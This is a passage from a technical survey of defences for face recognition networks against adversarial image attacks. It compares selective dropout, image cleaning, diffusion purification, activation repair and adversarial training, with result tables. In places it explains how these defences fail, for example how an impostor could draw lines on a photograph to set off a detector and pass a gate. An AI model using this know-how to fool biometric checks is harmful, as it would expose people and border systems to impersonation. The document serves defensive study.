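The median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle one of the 25 values in the surrounding block. A black line one pixel wide usually fills 5 of those 25 pixels, so the middle value comes from the skin around it and the line disappears. Flipped bits affect about 17% of the pixels, or roughly 4 per block, so the filter removes most of them too. It can't restore the eyes under a band 20 pixels high, because most blocks inside the band are entirely black. It also erases real details one or two pixels wide.

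Ordinary dropout switches off a random set of units at each training step, so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. All the units are normally on at recognition time. Selective dropout instead switches off a fixed set of filters at recognition time, without retraining. The later layers were trained with input from those filters, so removing them does some harm, and the method helps only if their distorted responses were doing more harm.

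If the photograph on file is not flagged, the system compares embeddings from two slightly different networks. An operator could avoid this by storing a second embedding of each enrolled person, computed with the reduced network.

### Which filters the score selects

The score measures the size of a change without adjusting for the filter's usual activation. Suppose a distortion raises filter A from its usual 100 to 110 and filter B from its usual 3 to 6. Selective dropout removes A first because it changed by 10 and B by only 3, even though A rose by just 10% and B doubled. Removing A discards 100 units of mostly correct signal to eliminate 10 units of error, whereas removing B would do the network little harm.

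The Canberra distance, which the group's own detector uses, would rank the two filters in the opposite order. It is 10/210 (about 0.05) for A and 3/9 (about 0.33) for B.

The ranking of layers has a related problem, because changes add up over more positions in a larger map. Under the Euclidean norm, a change of 0.1 at every position of a 112 by 112 map measures 11.2, while a change of 0.5 at every position of a 14 by 14 map measures only 7. Early layers usually have larger maps, so the score is biased towards them.

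Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, define a very similar score that corrects for map size. It is the average absolute change per value in a filter's map. With $n_i$ for the number of values in each map of layer $i$, $N$ for the number of image pairs and $I_k$ now an attacked image, the score is

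$$\sigma_{ij}=\frac{1}{N\,n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|\phi_{ij}(I_k)-\phi_{ij}(I'_k)\|_1$$

The two maps in the example now score 0.1 and 0.5, so the smaller map ranks higher. But all the maps within one layer are the same size, so filter A would still be switched off before filter B.

Zhang and colleagues also provide some support for targeting disturbed filters. They measured how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributed to the wrong answer by multiplying its activation by its weight for the wrong class, and report that the units most sensitive to an attack contribute most. However, their networks classified everyday photographs, and a unit that contributes to wrong answers may be just as important for right ones. Zhang and colleagues train the network to keep sensitive units stable instead of removing them.

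### How much recognition improves

Goswami and colleagues tested the correction on PaSC, MEDS and both versions of MBGC. The table shows GAR at 1% FAR, in per cent, and the last column shows the share of the lost GAR that the full correction regained. For example, LightCNN on MEDS lost 47.7 points and regained 19.7, or 41%.

| Collection | Network | Clean | Distorted | Median filter only | Filter removal only | Both | Loss regained |
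|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaSC | LightCNN | 60.5 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 30% |
| | VGG-Face | 54.3 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 26% |
| MEDS | LightCNN | 89.3 | 41.6 | 52.5 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 41% |
| | VGG-Face | 78.4 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 36.7 | 40.6 | 21% |
| MBGC, 8 KB | LightCNN | 86.9 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 81.7 | 86.2 | 94% |
| | VGG-Face | 51.8 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 70% |
| MBGC, 20 KB | LightCNN | 88.5 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 82.1 | 86.4 | 83% |
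| | VGG-Face | 52.7 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 71% |

The correction raises GAR in every row, but GAR comes close to the clean rate only on MBGC, where it had fallen least. In five of the eight rows the gain is between 10 and 11 points, which recovers nearly all of the loss for LightCNN on MBGC but about a quarter of the loss for VGG-Face on PaSC. After correction, VGG-Face still rejects three out of four same-person pairs on PaSC.

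For VGG-Face, the share of the loss that the correction regains depends on which of two clean baselines is right. With the lower baselines, reported elsewhere in the 2019 article, the correction would regain 61% of the loss on PaSC and 34% on MEDS, instead of 26% and 21%.

The distorted rates are also hard to reconcile with the earlier results for single distortions. LightCNN's five rates on MEDS average 62.4%, but the table gives 41.6% before correction and only 61.3% after it. Goswami and colleagues may have mixed all the distortions in one test, with a single threshold for every pair. In that case, if the eye band makes strangers look alike, it raises the threshold for all the other photographs as well.

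They don't break the recovery down by distortion either. The median filter should help with grid lines and flipped bits but do little for covered features. A breakdown would show whether switching off the network's filters makes up for this.

Filter removal alone works better than the median filter alone in all eight rows, by 1.6 to 4.9 points, and using both is always best. For LightCNN on the 8 KB version of MBGC, the median filter gains 2.2 points and filter removal 6.3, but together they gain 10.8. The two steps therefore seem to repair different damage, and each may make the other more effective.

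A useful control would be to switch off the same number of randomly chosen filters. Without it, the results show that the network handles these distortions better with some filters switched off, but not how much of the gain comes from choosing filters by their disturbance score.

### How many filters to remove

Goswami and colleagues also varied $\eta$ and $\kappa$ for VGG-Face. The table gives the GAR at 1% FAR after the full correction.

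| Layers ($\eta$) | MEDS, 3% of filters | MEDS, 5% | MEDS, 10% | PaSC, 3% of filters | PaSC, 5% | PaSC, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1% | 35.7% | 36.9% | 19.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 40.6% | 41.2% | 22.7% | 24.8% | 19.3% |
| 5 | 40.1% | 39.4% | 37.5% | 20.3% | 19.1% | 18.7% |

The results for three layers and 5% of filters match those in the recovery table, so these were presumably the chosen settings. They gave the best result on PaSC and were only 0.6 points below the best on MEDS.

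Removing 10% of the filters in three layers makes little difference on MEDS but lowers GAR on PaSC from 24.8% to 19.3%. Median filtering alone achieved 19.4% on PaSC, so removing that many filters cancels the whole benefit of switching filters off. With five layers, removing 5% of the filters is enough to lower GAR on PaSC below the median filtering result.

The way the removed filters are spread across layers also matters. If the layers are equally wide, removing 5% of the filters from each of three layers takes out as many as removing 3% from each of five. The two settings perform almost equally well on MEDS, at 40.6% and 40.1%, but on PaSC the first reaches 24.8% and the second 20.3%.

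Goswami and colleagues conclude that more filters can be dropped when the face image is of high quality. A sharp photograph probably produces the same evidence of identity in many filters, so the network can lose some of them, while a blurred one probably produces less of this duplicate evidence. An operator who receives both kinds would have to set the number of dropped filters cautiously or adjust it to the quality of each image.

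The harm from removing more filters suggests that disturbed filters still carry useful information. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, tested this more directly on VGG-16, a classifier of everyday photographs. When they masked the noise in the most vulnerable half of the first layer's filters, accuracy under a universal perturbation rose from 25% to 67%, close to the 69% accuracy on clean images. Selective dropout can't achieve this because switching a filter off removes its signal along with the noise.

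### Small perturbations and unseen distortions

Selective dropout was much less successful against DeepFool. On PaSC, DeepFool lowered VGG-Face's GAR from 54.3% to 28.6%, and selective dropout raised it to only 28.8%, recovering less than 1% of the loss. On MEDS, DeepFool did not lower the GAR.

A lack of training on the attack probably doesn't explain this, because in 2018 Goswami and colleagues also trained the method on DeepFool and universal perturbations, using a smaller set of Multi-PIE faces.

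A more likely reason is that a small perturbation affects many filters rather than a few. Some filters respond far more than others to the strong edges of a black line. But if a perturbation disturbs all the filters in a layer about equally, removing 5% of them leaves about 95% of the disturbance in that layer, and the method removes no filters from most layers.

For DeepFool, Goswami and colleagues also replaced the Euclidean norm with a normalised inner product, which partly addresses the problem with the raw score by comparing the patterns in two maps and ignoring their overall strength. The corrected GAR at 1% FAR rose slightly, from 28.8% to 29.1% on PaSC and from 78.7% to 79.8% on MEDS. With the threshold at the equal error rate, however, the corrected GAR on PaSC fell from 79.5% to 78.0%, below the 79.8% without any correction. Neither measure repaired the damage, so the test provides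 little evidence about which would select better filters for visible distortions.

The choice of filters also depends on the mix of distortions used in training. Suppose filter C changes by 20 under the eye band and not at all under the other four distortions, while filter D changes by 3 under all five. With equal numbers of each distortion, the total changes of C and D are in the ratio 20 to 15, so the method removes C first, even though C works normally on photographs with grid lines.

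Goswami and colleagues report that the correction also works on similar unseen distortions, for example when it is trained on grid lines and applied to flipped bits, but that very different attacks need further research. They give no figures for either case. The median filter may account for much of the transfer from grid lines to flipped bits, because it removes both without any training.

### When the detector makes a mistake

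If the detector misses an altered photograph, the system uses the ordinary embedding and the attack has its full effect. The risk is greatest with attacks the detector was not trained on. For DeepFool, one such attack, its accuracy on PaSC was 50.6%. If that is the accuracy at the equal error rate, about half the altered photographs would skip the correction and about half the clean ones would receive it.

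After a false alarm, an unaltered face goes through the median filter and the reduced network. Goswami and colleagues don't report how well the system recognises such faces, which is a serious gap in the evaluation. The MBGC results suggest that the loss of accuracy is small on good photographs. With half the images distorted, LightCNN's corrected GAR on the 8 KB version was 0.7 points below the clean rate, and the network should recognise a clean face after correction at least as well as a distorted one.

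On PaSC, the corrected rates remain 24 to 30 points below the clean ones, and the results don't show how much of that gap comes from harm done by the correction and how much from distortion it failed to repair. This matters because the detector's false alarms include photographs that are badly lit or of exceptionally poor quality, and losing more detail would probably harm recognition of these faces the most.

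At a working gate, most flagged photographs would be false alarms because real attacks are rare. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition whose hidden test included grid lines, flipped bits and two gradient attacks. The winning detector missed 0.19% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean images. If 100 of 100,000 travellers presented an altered image, that detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 3,470 honest travellers, so 97% of the photographs sent for correction would need none. Another team's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% of clean images (about 430 travellers) but missed 8.73% of the attacks (about nine of the 100).

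The correction's effect on clean faces therefore matters more to most travellers than the recovery figures do. If the correction doesn't make clean faces harder to recognise, the system could apply it to every photograph without needing a detector. Otherwise, each false alarm increases the risk that the gate rejects an honest traveller.

Grid lines can defeat both steps. In the competition, the detector with few false alarms had an AUROC of 0.989 overall but only 0.773 on grid lines. The same team also entered the most robust recogniser, which blurs each image first. Its equal error rate rose from 4.1% on clean pairs to 24.2% when grid lines crossed the faces. Tremoço and colleagues recommend hybrid systems that combine detection with resilient recognition, a design Goswami and colleagues proposed in 2018.

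Whether to correct a flagged image or reject it depends on the setting. At a border gate, an officer can look at the traveller or take another photograph, so rejection takes a few minutes and avoids relying on a partial repair. In a police search, the altered image may be the only one available, and a corrected embedding that finds the right person 40% of the time could still be useful. Theagarajan and Bhanu's *Defending Black Box Facial Recognition Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks* describes a system that combines the two responses. It cleans a face image repeatedly, checks the result as it goes and can reject the image.

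## Cleaning the image, repairing features and retraining the network

Selective dropout barely helped against DeepFool, probably because DeepFool's small perturbations disturb so many filters that switching off a few makes little difference. Other defences clean the photograph before it reaches the network, correct activations instead of deleting them, or train the network so that a perturbation moves the embedding less.

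### Compression, smoothing and random resizing

The simplest cleaning methods are ordinary image operations such as smoothing, which replaces each pixel value with the average of a small block around it. Suppose a perturbation raises and lowers neighbouring values by 8 steps in a chessboard pattern. Any 3 by 3 block holds five raised values and four lowered ones, or the reverse, so averaging leaves a change of only 8/9 of a step. But smoothing barely changes a perturbation that brightens a whole cheek by 8 steps. It also blurs eyelashes and fine wrinkles, which a network may need to tell people apart.

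JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step $q$:

$$\hat c=q\cdot\operatorname{round}(c/q)$$

If $q$ is 20, a pattern of strength 3 becomes 0, and it still becomes 0 if a perturbation has raised it to 7, so compression removes the perturbation. A pattern of strength 9 also becomes 0, but if a perturbation raises it to 13, it becomes 20, so compression enlarges the change from 4 to 20. Most fine patterns in a face photograph are weak, and JPEG uses larger steps for fine patterns, so it removes fine noise more often than it enlarges it.

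Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values. Keeping three of the eight bits gives eight levels, about 36 steps apart. If the values are spread evenly, raising them all by 8 steps before rounding leaves about 78% on the same level and moves the other 22% up by about 36 steps, so the average change is still 8 steps. Because a sign attack adds up tiny contributions from tens of thousands of values, this rounding barely weakens it.

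A fourth method resizes the image by a random amount and pads it with a blank border. This exploits a weakness of fine-grained noise, which Parlayıcı and colleagues found can lose most of its effect when the sampling grid shifts by half a pixel.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested three of these methods on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) in *RobFR*, an early benchmark of attacks on face networks. For each pair of photographs, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the decision. They reported the median, the bound at which half the attacks succeed. For dodging with the iterated sign method, the medians for 15 ordinary networks ranged from 1.1 to 1.8 steps out of 255. The median was 2.0 with bit-depth reduction, 2.8 with JPEG compression and 4.6 with random resizing and padding. Accuracy on unattacked photographs stayed between 99.4% and 99.6%.

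These methods barely affect recognition of clean photographs, but an attacker who has the network's parameters can defeat them with a slightly larger perturbation that is still very hard to see. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction gave no clear benefit against the Carlini-Wagner attack, since their medians fell within the range for the ordinary networks.

Filters do even less against attacks that edit the face itself. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, tested six filters, including blurring and JPEG, on photographs altered by two attacks that use image generators. BoundStyle, their own attack, changes features such as apparent age, lighting and head pose. DiffPrivate makes similar edits but seems to add fine noise as well. The attacker knew the network but not the filter. The best filter raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points under DiffPrivate but by only 6 under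 BoundStyle. An analysis of the altered pixels fits this result, because BoundStyle puts over 90% of its change into coarser patterns than DiffPrivate does, and filters can't reverse edits such as a change in apparent age.

### Learned purification

A purifier is a network that takes in a photograph and produces a cleaned one. Its designers can make training pairs by perturbing clean photographs. With $P$ for the purifier and $F$ for the face network, a typical objective is

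$$\min_P\ \|P(x+\delta)-x\|_2^2+\lambda\big(1-\operatorname{sim}(F(P(x+\delta)),F(x))\big)$$

The first term rewards the purifier for restoring the original pixels and the second for restoring the original embedding, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

Used alone, the first term can make the purifier remove identifying details along with the noise. Suppose a damaged patch of cheek fits a face with a mole and a face without one equally well. The purifier minimizes the squared error, on average, by drawing a mole at half strength. Over a whole face, this averaging pulls the result towards the features most people share. The second term counteracts this, but only for details that affect the embedding of the network used in training.

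A learned cleaner can do much better than a fixed one. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) lists results from a 2022 test by Kao and colleagues on CIFAR-10. A denoising autoencoder restored the right label for 45% to 73% of attacked images, depending on the attack. Blurring restored it for 27% to 32%, and JPEG compression for 0% to 40%.

For faces, Deb and colleagues trained a purifier alongside the FaceGuard detector, and it raised ArcFace's GAR at 0.1% FAR from 34.27% to 77.46%. The system would still reject more than one in five same-person pairs.

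Kilany and Mahfouz describe purification as changing only the images judged to be adversarial, because cleaning real photographs would cause more false rejections. The detector's mistakes therefore affect purification, as they do selective dropout.

Diffusion models offer a way to purify images without any examples of attacks. Such a model learns to remove random noise from pictures, and DiffPure, published in 2022, uses one to clean attacked images. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls it the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. As *Fragile by Design* (2025) explains, DiffPure first adds noise to the suspect image $x'$ and then lets the model remove it:

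$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z,\qquad \hat x=D(x_{\text{noisy}})$$

Here $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, $D$ is the diffusion model, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original image remains.

The linear example suggests that the added noise does not simply hide the perturbation. In that example, 37,632 inputs had weights of about 0.001, and a perturbation of 2/255 raised the similarity score by 0.30. With $\alpha=0.99$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255. Its contributions to the score mostly cancel, so it typically moves the score by only 0.02, which is too little to hide the 0.30 increase from the perturbation.

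Most of the cleaning happens during denoising. The perturbation now lies under noise more than ten times its size, so the model can't separate the two and removes both. It then fills in details that are likely given its training pictures. It also removes and replaces fine details of the real face, such as a traveller's faint scar or the exact curve of an eyelid. When $\alpha$ is small, little more than pose and colouring survives, and the result may be a clean, convincing photograph of a different person.

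Morimoto and colleagues showed how much the amount of noise matters, even without a diffusion model. They made 25 noisy copies of each attacked CIFAR-10 image and took a majority vote of the network's answers. For images attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method, the vote was right 3.8% of the time when the noise had an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.001, 81.8% at a norm of 1 and 14.9% at a norm of 10. The noise worked this well partly because these images lay just across a decision boundary.

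Shapira and colleagues also tried DiffPure on faces, where it raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points under DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 points under BoundStyle. A face edited to look a few years older is still a plausible face, so the diffusion model is unlikely to undo the edit, while the cleaning still removes some of the detail that identifies the person. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) also lists unrestricted attacks as a main weakness of purifiers, along with slowness.

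When people alter their own photographs to avoid being recognised, purification can help others identify them. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) points out that in DiffProtect, a privacy tool that uses a diffusion model, the model's denoising step can remove part of the protection the tool is meant to add.

### Attacking the image again

Morimoto and colleagues correct an attacked image by attacking it a second time. Many attacks stop as soon as the network's answer changes, which leaves the image just past a decision boundary. A small push away from the wrong answer should then move the image back across that boundary.

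Suppose a detector has flagged the image $x_a$, which the network labels $y_a$. The simplest version of the method computes one gradient and moves the image along its sign:

$$x_a'=x_a+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal L(x_a,y_a)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ rises as the network becomes less confident in $y_a$. The method starts with a tiny $\epsilon$, increases it until the label changes, and reports the new label as the correct one. It needs no training and no knowledge of the original attack.

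Morimoto and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with seven untargeted attacks. It restored the right label in 91% to 100% of cases. It usually reversed even a black-box attack that alters a few pixels heavily and uses no gradients.

However, the attacks were very small. The average perturbation from the iterated sign method on CIFAR-10 had an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.27, and undoing the attack took a change of only about 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 8/255 allows a norm of up to 1.74 on images of that size. An attacker who used the whole bound would push the image much further past the boundary, and undoing the attack would be less certain to work.

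Morimoto and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which pushed images towards the label that the network ranked fifth. Against single-step FGSM attacks, the correction's success rate fell to about 12% on CIFAR-10 and 14% to 16% on ImageNet, because another class often lay between the wrong label and the right one and the second attack ended there. The iterated sign method moved the images much less, and the correction still worked in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it worked in 81% to 95%. On ImageNet, it worked in only 52% to 57% of cases against HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that changed the photographs heavily.

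A false alarm does more harm here than with selective dropout. The method keeps going until the label changes, so any correctly labelled clean image that the detector flags ends up with a wrong label. With one detector, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.6%. Another detector raised fewer false alarms and kept clean accuracy at 96.4%, but the combined system then labelled only about 42% of FGSM images correctly.

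Morimoto and colleagues didn't test faces, and the idea doesn't suit verification well. A matcher has only two answers, so if the detector is right that an attack has changed the decision, the correct answer is the other one, and no second attack is needed to find it. Reversing the decision could be dangerous if the detector is wrong, because a stranger whom the gate has correctly rejected could draw a few black lines across the photograph, set off the detector and be let in.

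Identification involves many possible names, so a second attack could at least suggest one. But an impersonator chooses the victim, who may well rank far below the impersonator's natural lookalikes. This situation resembles the targeted attacks on which the method did worst.

### Repairing activations inside the network

A defence can act on the hidden layers once the image has entered the network. Sun and colleagues took a vote among the middle layers, which leaves the activations unchanged. Three other methods change the activations, but less bluntly than selective dropout, which sets the same filters to zero for every flagged photograph.

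Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues published in 2018, removes activations at random. Let $h_z$ be the $z$-th activation in a layer. The method draws $r$ activations, with replacement, and the chance of picking a given one in each draw is

$$p_z=\frac{|h_z|}{\sum_k|h_k|}$$

The method sets to zero every activation that was never drawn. It keeps an activation with probability $1-(1-p_z)^r$ and divides each kept activation by this probability so that its average stays the same. With activations of 6, 3 and 1 and two draws, the probabilities of being kept are 84%, 51% and 19%. The first activation becomes about 7.1 if kept and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 6.

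Pruning needs no retraining and no examples of attacks. It tends to remove weak activations, whereas selective dropout removes the ones that changed most in training examples. Random pruning might disrupt a perturbation that relies on many small contributions. Athalye and colleagues (2018) overcame this defence by averaging the gradient over many random prunings, and reduced the accuracy of a pruned CIFAR-10 network to 0%. In a face matcher, the randomness would also give the same photograph a slightly different embedding each time, which would probably lower some genuine scores.

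Borkar and colleagues keep the disturbed filters and repair their output. They find the vulnerable filters from the weights alone. If $W_{ij}$ holds the weights of filter $j$ in layer $i$, then a change of at most $\|\delta\|_\infty$ in each of the filter's inputs can change any value in its map by at most

$$\|W_{ij}\|_1\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A filter with 27 weights of average size 0.1 has an $\ell_1$ norm of 2.7, so a perturbation of 8/255 can move its output by up to 0.085. Borkar and colleagues rank the filters in a layer by this norm and put the top half into a set $S_i$. A small trained network $R_i$, the regeneration unit, then replaces the maps of those filters:

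$$\tilde\phi_{ij}(I)=\begin{cases}R_i\big(\phi_{iS_i}(I)\big)_j & j\in S_i\\[2pt]\phi_{ij}(I) & j\notin S_i\end{cases}$$

The original network stays fixed. Only the units learn, from clean and perturbed images, to produce maps that lead to the right label.

Selective dropout would discard these maps along with any information they carry about the face, whereas the regeneration unit is meant to subtract the noise and keep the signal. The unit can also treat half of a layer, while selective dropout hurt results on PaSC when it removed just 10% of the filters in three layers.

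The defence targets universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image, so the units have something consistent to learn. A perturbation computed for one photograph disturbs the feature maps in its own way and should be harder to repair. A face matcher would also need a different training objective, perhaps one that rewards the network for reproducing the clean embedding.

Bai and colleagues (2021) based channel-wise activation suppressing on the observation that, in their networks, a clean image activated some filters strongly and others hardly at all, while an attacked image activated them more evenly. (A channel is the map of one filter.) This is broadly consistent with Gorton and Lewis's finding that nearly three times as many features were active in the last stage under PGD as with clean images.

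The method adds a small classifier to a layer. Let $g_j(I)$ be the average of filter $j$'s map and $M_{jc}$ the weight that links filter $j$ to class $c$. The small classifier picks a class, and the method multiplies each map by its weight for that class:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\sum_j M_{jc}\,g_j(I),\qquad \tilde\phi_{ij}(I)=M_{j\hat c}\,\phi_{ij}(I)$$

Suppose a filter contributes almost nothing to recognising Anna and has a weight of 0.05 for her. If an attack raises its activation from 0 to 4, the next layer receives only 0.2. The same filter may have a weight of 0.9 for Ben, so its activation passes almost unchanged in his photographs. Selective dropout cannot make this distinction because it drops the same filters for everyone.

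The drawback is that the network must be retrained, together with the weights, on attacked images. During training, the method uses the weights for the correct class, but in use it relies on the small classifier's prediction to select them. If an attack makes that classifier label a photograph of Anna as Ben, the method will strengthen the wrong filters. The method is also harder to apply to a face matcher, because the traveller at the gate is not among the training classes and so has no weights.

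### Training on attacked faces

Adversarial training changes the weights of the whole network. At every step, it attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to make the attack fail. In the version for face networks that Yang and colleagues use, $\omega$ stands for the weights that produce the embedding and $W$ for one direction per training person:

$$\min_{\omega,W}\ \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_k\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(F_\omega(x_k+\delta_k),\,y_k,\,W\big)$$

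The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation of each photograph. Yang and colleagues use PGD with nine steps of 1/255 and a bound of 8/255. The outer minimisation then takes one ordinary training step on the perturbed photographs. Each update therefore needs about ten gradient calculations instead of one, but recognition takes no longer once training is over.

The loss $\mathcal L$ can be a plain classification loss or a margin-based one such as ArcFace's. Yang and colleagues tried several, together with TRADES, which also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image. The table gives their results on LFW. The last two columns show the median size of the smallest perturbation that succeeded with the iterated sign method, measured on the 0–255 pixel scale.

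| Training | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary networks | 98.2–99.7% | 1.1–1.8 | 0.8–1.4 |
| PGD, classification loss | 91.3% | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| PGD, SphereFace loss | 88.9% | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 86.2% | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| PGD, additive-margin loss | 85.0% | 9.9 | 10.6 |

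Adversarial training multiplies the perturbation an attacker needs by at least five. The medians are all above the training bound of 8, so more than half of the pairs withstand an iterated attack of that size. The protection is weaker against perturbations measured by their $\ell_2$ norm. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises that norm, PGD training raised the median for dodging from between 0.54 and 0.85 to about 2.1, a factor of roughly two and a half to four.

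Adversarial training makes the networks much less accurate even when no one is attacking them. On a collection considered easy, the ordinary networks misjudge fewer than 2% of pairs, while the adversarially trained ones misjudge 9% to 15%, which is too many for use at an airport. Some of the gap may come from the training data, since the adversarially trained networks were trained on CASIA-WebFace, which is small by current standards.

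*Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) reports a smaller loss, with accuracy falling only slightly on LFW and on a collection of YouTube videos. Its method attacks and trains the embedding directly, which is closer to what a matcher does. The people who pass through the gate have no label in $W$, and Zhong and Deng found that attacks on embeddings transferred better than attacks on labels. A network that resists label attacks may therefore be less safe than it appears.

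A triplet objective avoids labels. It takes a photograph $a$, another photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of someone else, and minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sim}(F(a+\delta),F(n))-\operatorname{sim}(F(a+\delta),F(p))+m\big)$$

where $m$ is a small margin. Suppose $m$ is 0.1, and the clean photograph scores 0.70 against $p$ and 0.20 against $n$. The loss is zero and the network has nothing to learn. If an attack changes the scores to 0.30 and 0.35, the loss becomes 0.15, and training pulls $a+\delta$ back towards the right person.

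Shapira and colleagues use such an objective in StyleAT, which trains face networks to resist edits of age, pose and lighting. They start from an existing network and add up three triplet losses, one each for clean faces, faces edited by BoundStyle, and edited faces with added PGD noise. To save time, they run BoundStyle for 3 steps in training but 30 in the tests. Training one network still took four days on eight graphics processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation.

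They compared StyleAT with an undefended network and with DOA, which trains on faces partly covered by adversarial patches. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that a ResNet accepted at a threshold set for 1% FAR on clean LFW pairs. The attacker has full knowledge of each network. A higher budget allows a stronger edit, but the budgets of the two attacks are on different scales.

| Photographs | Defence | Clean | BoundStyle, budget 1 | BoundStyle, budget 2 | BoundStyle, budget 3 | DiffPrivate, budget 4 | DiffPrivate, budget 6 |
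|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | None | 99.1 | 93.5 | 70.8 | 39.5 | 71.8 | 33.8 |
| | DOA | 99.1 | 94.9 | 69.4 | 35.4 | 85.6 | 42.6 |
| | StyleAT | 99.5 | 97.7 | 84.3 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 47.2 |
| VGG-Face | None | 100.0 | 84.0 | 59.6 | 34.6 | 30.3 | 17.4 |
| | DOA | 99.4 | 82.7 | 55.8 | 28.9 | 38.1 | 16.1 |
| | StyleAT | 100.0 | 88.5 | 65.4 | 35.3 | 41.9 | 18.1 |

StyleAT helps in every attacked column, including under DiffPrivate, which it was not trained on. The gains are larger on LFW than on VGG-Face, where they are close to zero under the strongest edits.

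Retraining caused no loss of accuracy on clean photographs, but the test can hardly show that this improves on the earlier results. It used 216 same-person pairs from LFW, so the rise from 99.1% to 99.5% amounts to a single pair. These networks already score close to the maximum on both collections. Yang and colleagues also counted errors on different-person pairs, whereas Shapira and colleagues tested no impersonation. Their training may also be gentler, with only two PGD steps.

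It also isn't obvious that a network should match a face to the original person after the strongest edits, because people usually don't. In a study with 181 participants, people matched about 85% of clean same-person pairs, 64.8% at a BoundStyle budget of 1 and 33.2% at a budget of 3.

The result also depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. With StyleAT, a second network, RepVGG, accepted 88.9% of LFW pairs under the strongest DiffPrivate edits when the attacker computed the edits on the undefended version, but 50.0% when the attacker used the defended network itself.

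Adversarial training can also protect against other kinds of attack. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* tested its synthetic faces on the adversarially trained networks from RobFR, which resisted them, while a network with a certified guarantee against small perturbations did not. But Kilany and Mahfouz warn that networks trained against specific attacks remain vulnerable to others. Training a network to resist noise of 8/255 does not specifically teach it to handle an artificial beard.

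### The defences side by side

The tests used different networks, photographs, attacks and measures, so a higher number in one row does not mean that defence is better. In the RobFR rows, accuracy under attack is 50% by construction, and the rows differ in the bound at which accuracy falls to that level. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Defence | What it changes | Recogniser retrained? | Clean result | Result under attack | Tested on faces? |
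|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction (Yang and colleagues) | Image | No | 99.6% accuracy, LFW | 50% at 2.0/255, iterated sign method, dodging | Yes |
| JPEG compression (Yang and colleagues) | Image | No | 99.6% accuracy, LFW | 50% at 2.8/255, same attack | Yes |
| Random resizing and padding (Yang and colleagues) | Image | No | 99.4% accuracy, LFW | 50% at 4.6/255, same attack | Yes |
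| FaceGuard purifier (Deb and colleagues) | Image | No, but the purifier needs training | – | 77.46% GAR at 0.1% FAR on adversarial faces; 34.27% without it | Yes |
| DiffPure (Shapira and colleagues) | Image | No | – | Up to 36.6 points higher under DiffPrivate, up to 6.0 lower under BoundStyle | Yes |
| Second attack (Morimoto and colleagues) | Image, using the network's gradient | No | 86.6% accuracy, CIFAR-10, with a detector | 99.0% under the iterated sign method, 63.1% under FGSM | No |
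| Selective dropout (Goswami and colleagues) | Image and selected filters | No | 54.3% GAR at 1% FAR, VGG-Face on PaSC, before any correction | 28.8% under DeepFool; 28.6% without it | Yes |
| Vote of the middle blocks (Sun and colleagues) | Final decision | No | 82.77% accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 44.17% under AutoPGD, 8/255 | No |
| Random activation pruning (Dhillon and colleagues) | Activations | No | – | 0% under an attack that averages over the random choices, CIFAR-10 | No |
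| Feature regeneration (Borkar and colleagues) | Output of the most vulnerable filters | No, but the added units need training | – | – | No |
| Channel suppression (Bai and colleagues) | Strength of every filter in a layer | Yes | – | – | No |
| Adversarial training with PGD (Yang and colleagues) | All weights | Yes | 91.3% accuracy, LFW | 50% at 10.3/255, iterated sign method, dodging | Yes |
| StyleAT (Shapira and colleagues) | All weights | Yes, from an existing network | 99.5% of same-person pairs, LFW | 84.3% under BoundStyle, budget 2 | Yes |

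## How far the tests of these defences reach

A detection rate or a recovered GAR holds for the attacks, photographs and threshold used in one test. An operator wants to know how well the defence will handle other attacks, including attacks by someone who has studied the defence.

### What a test has to specify

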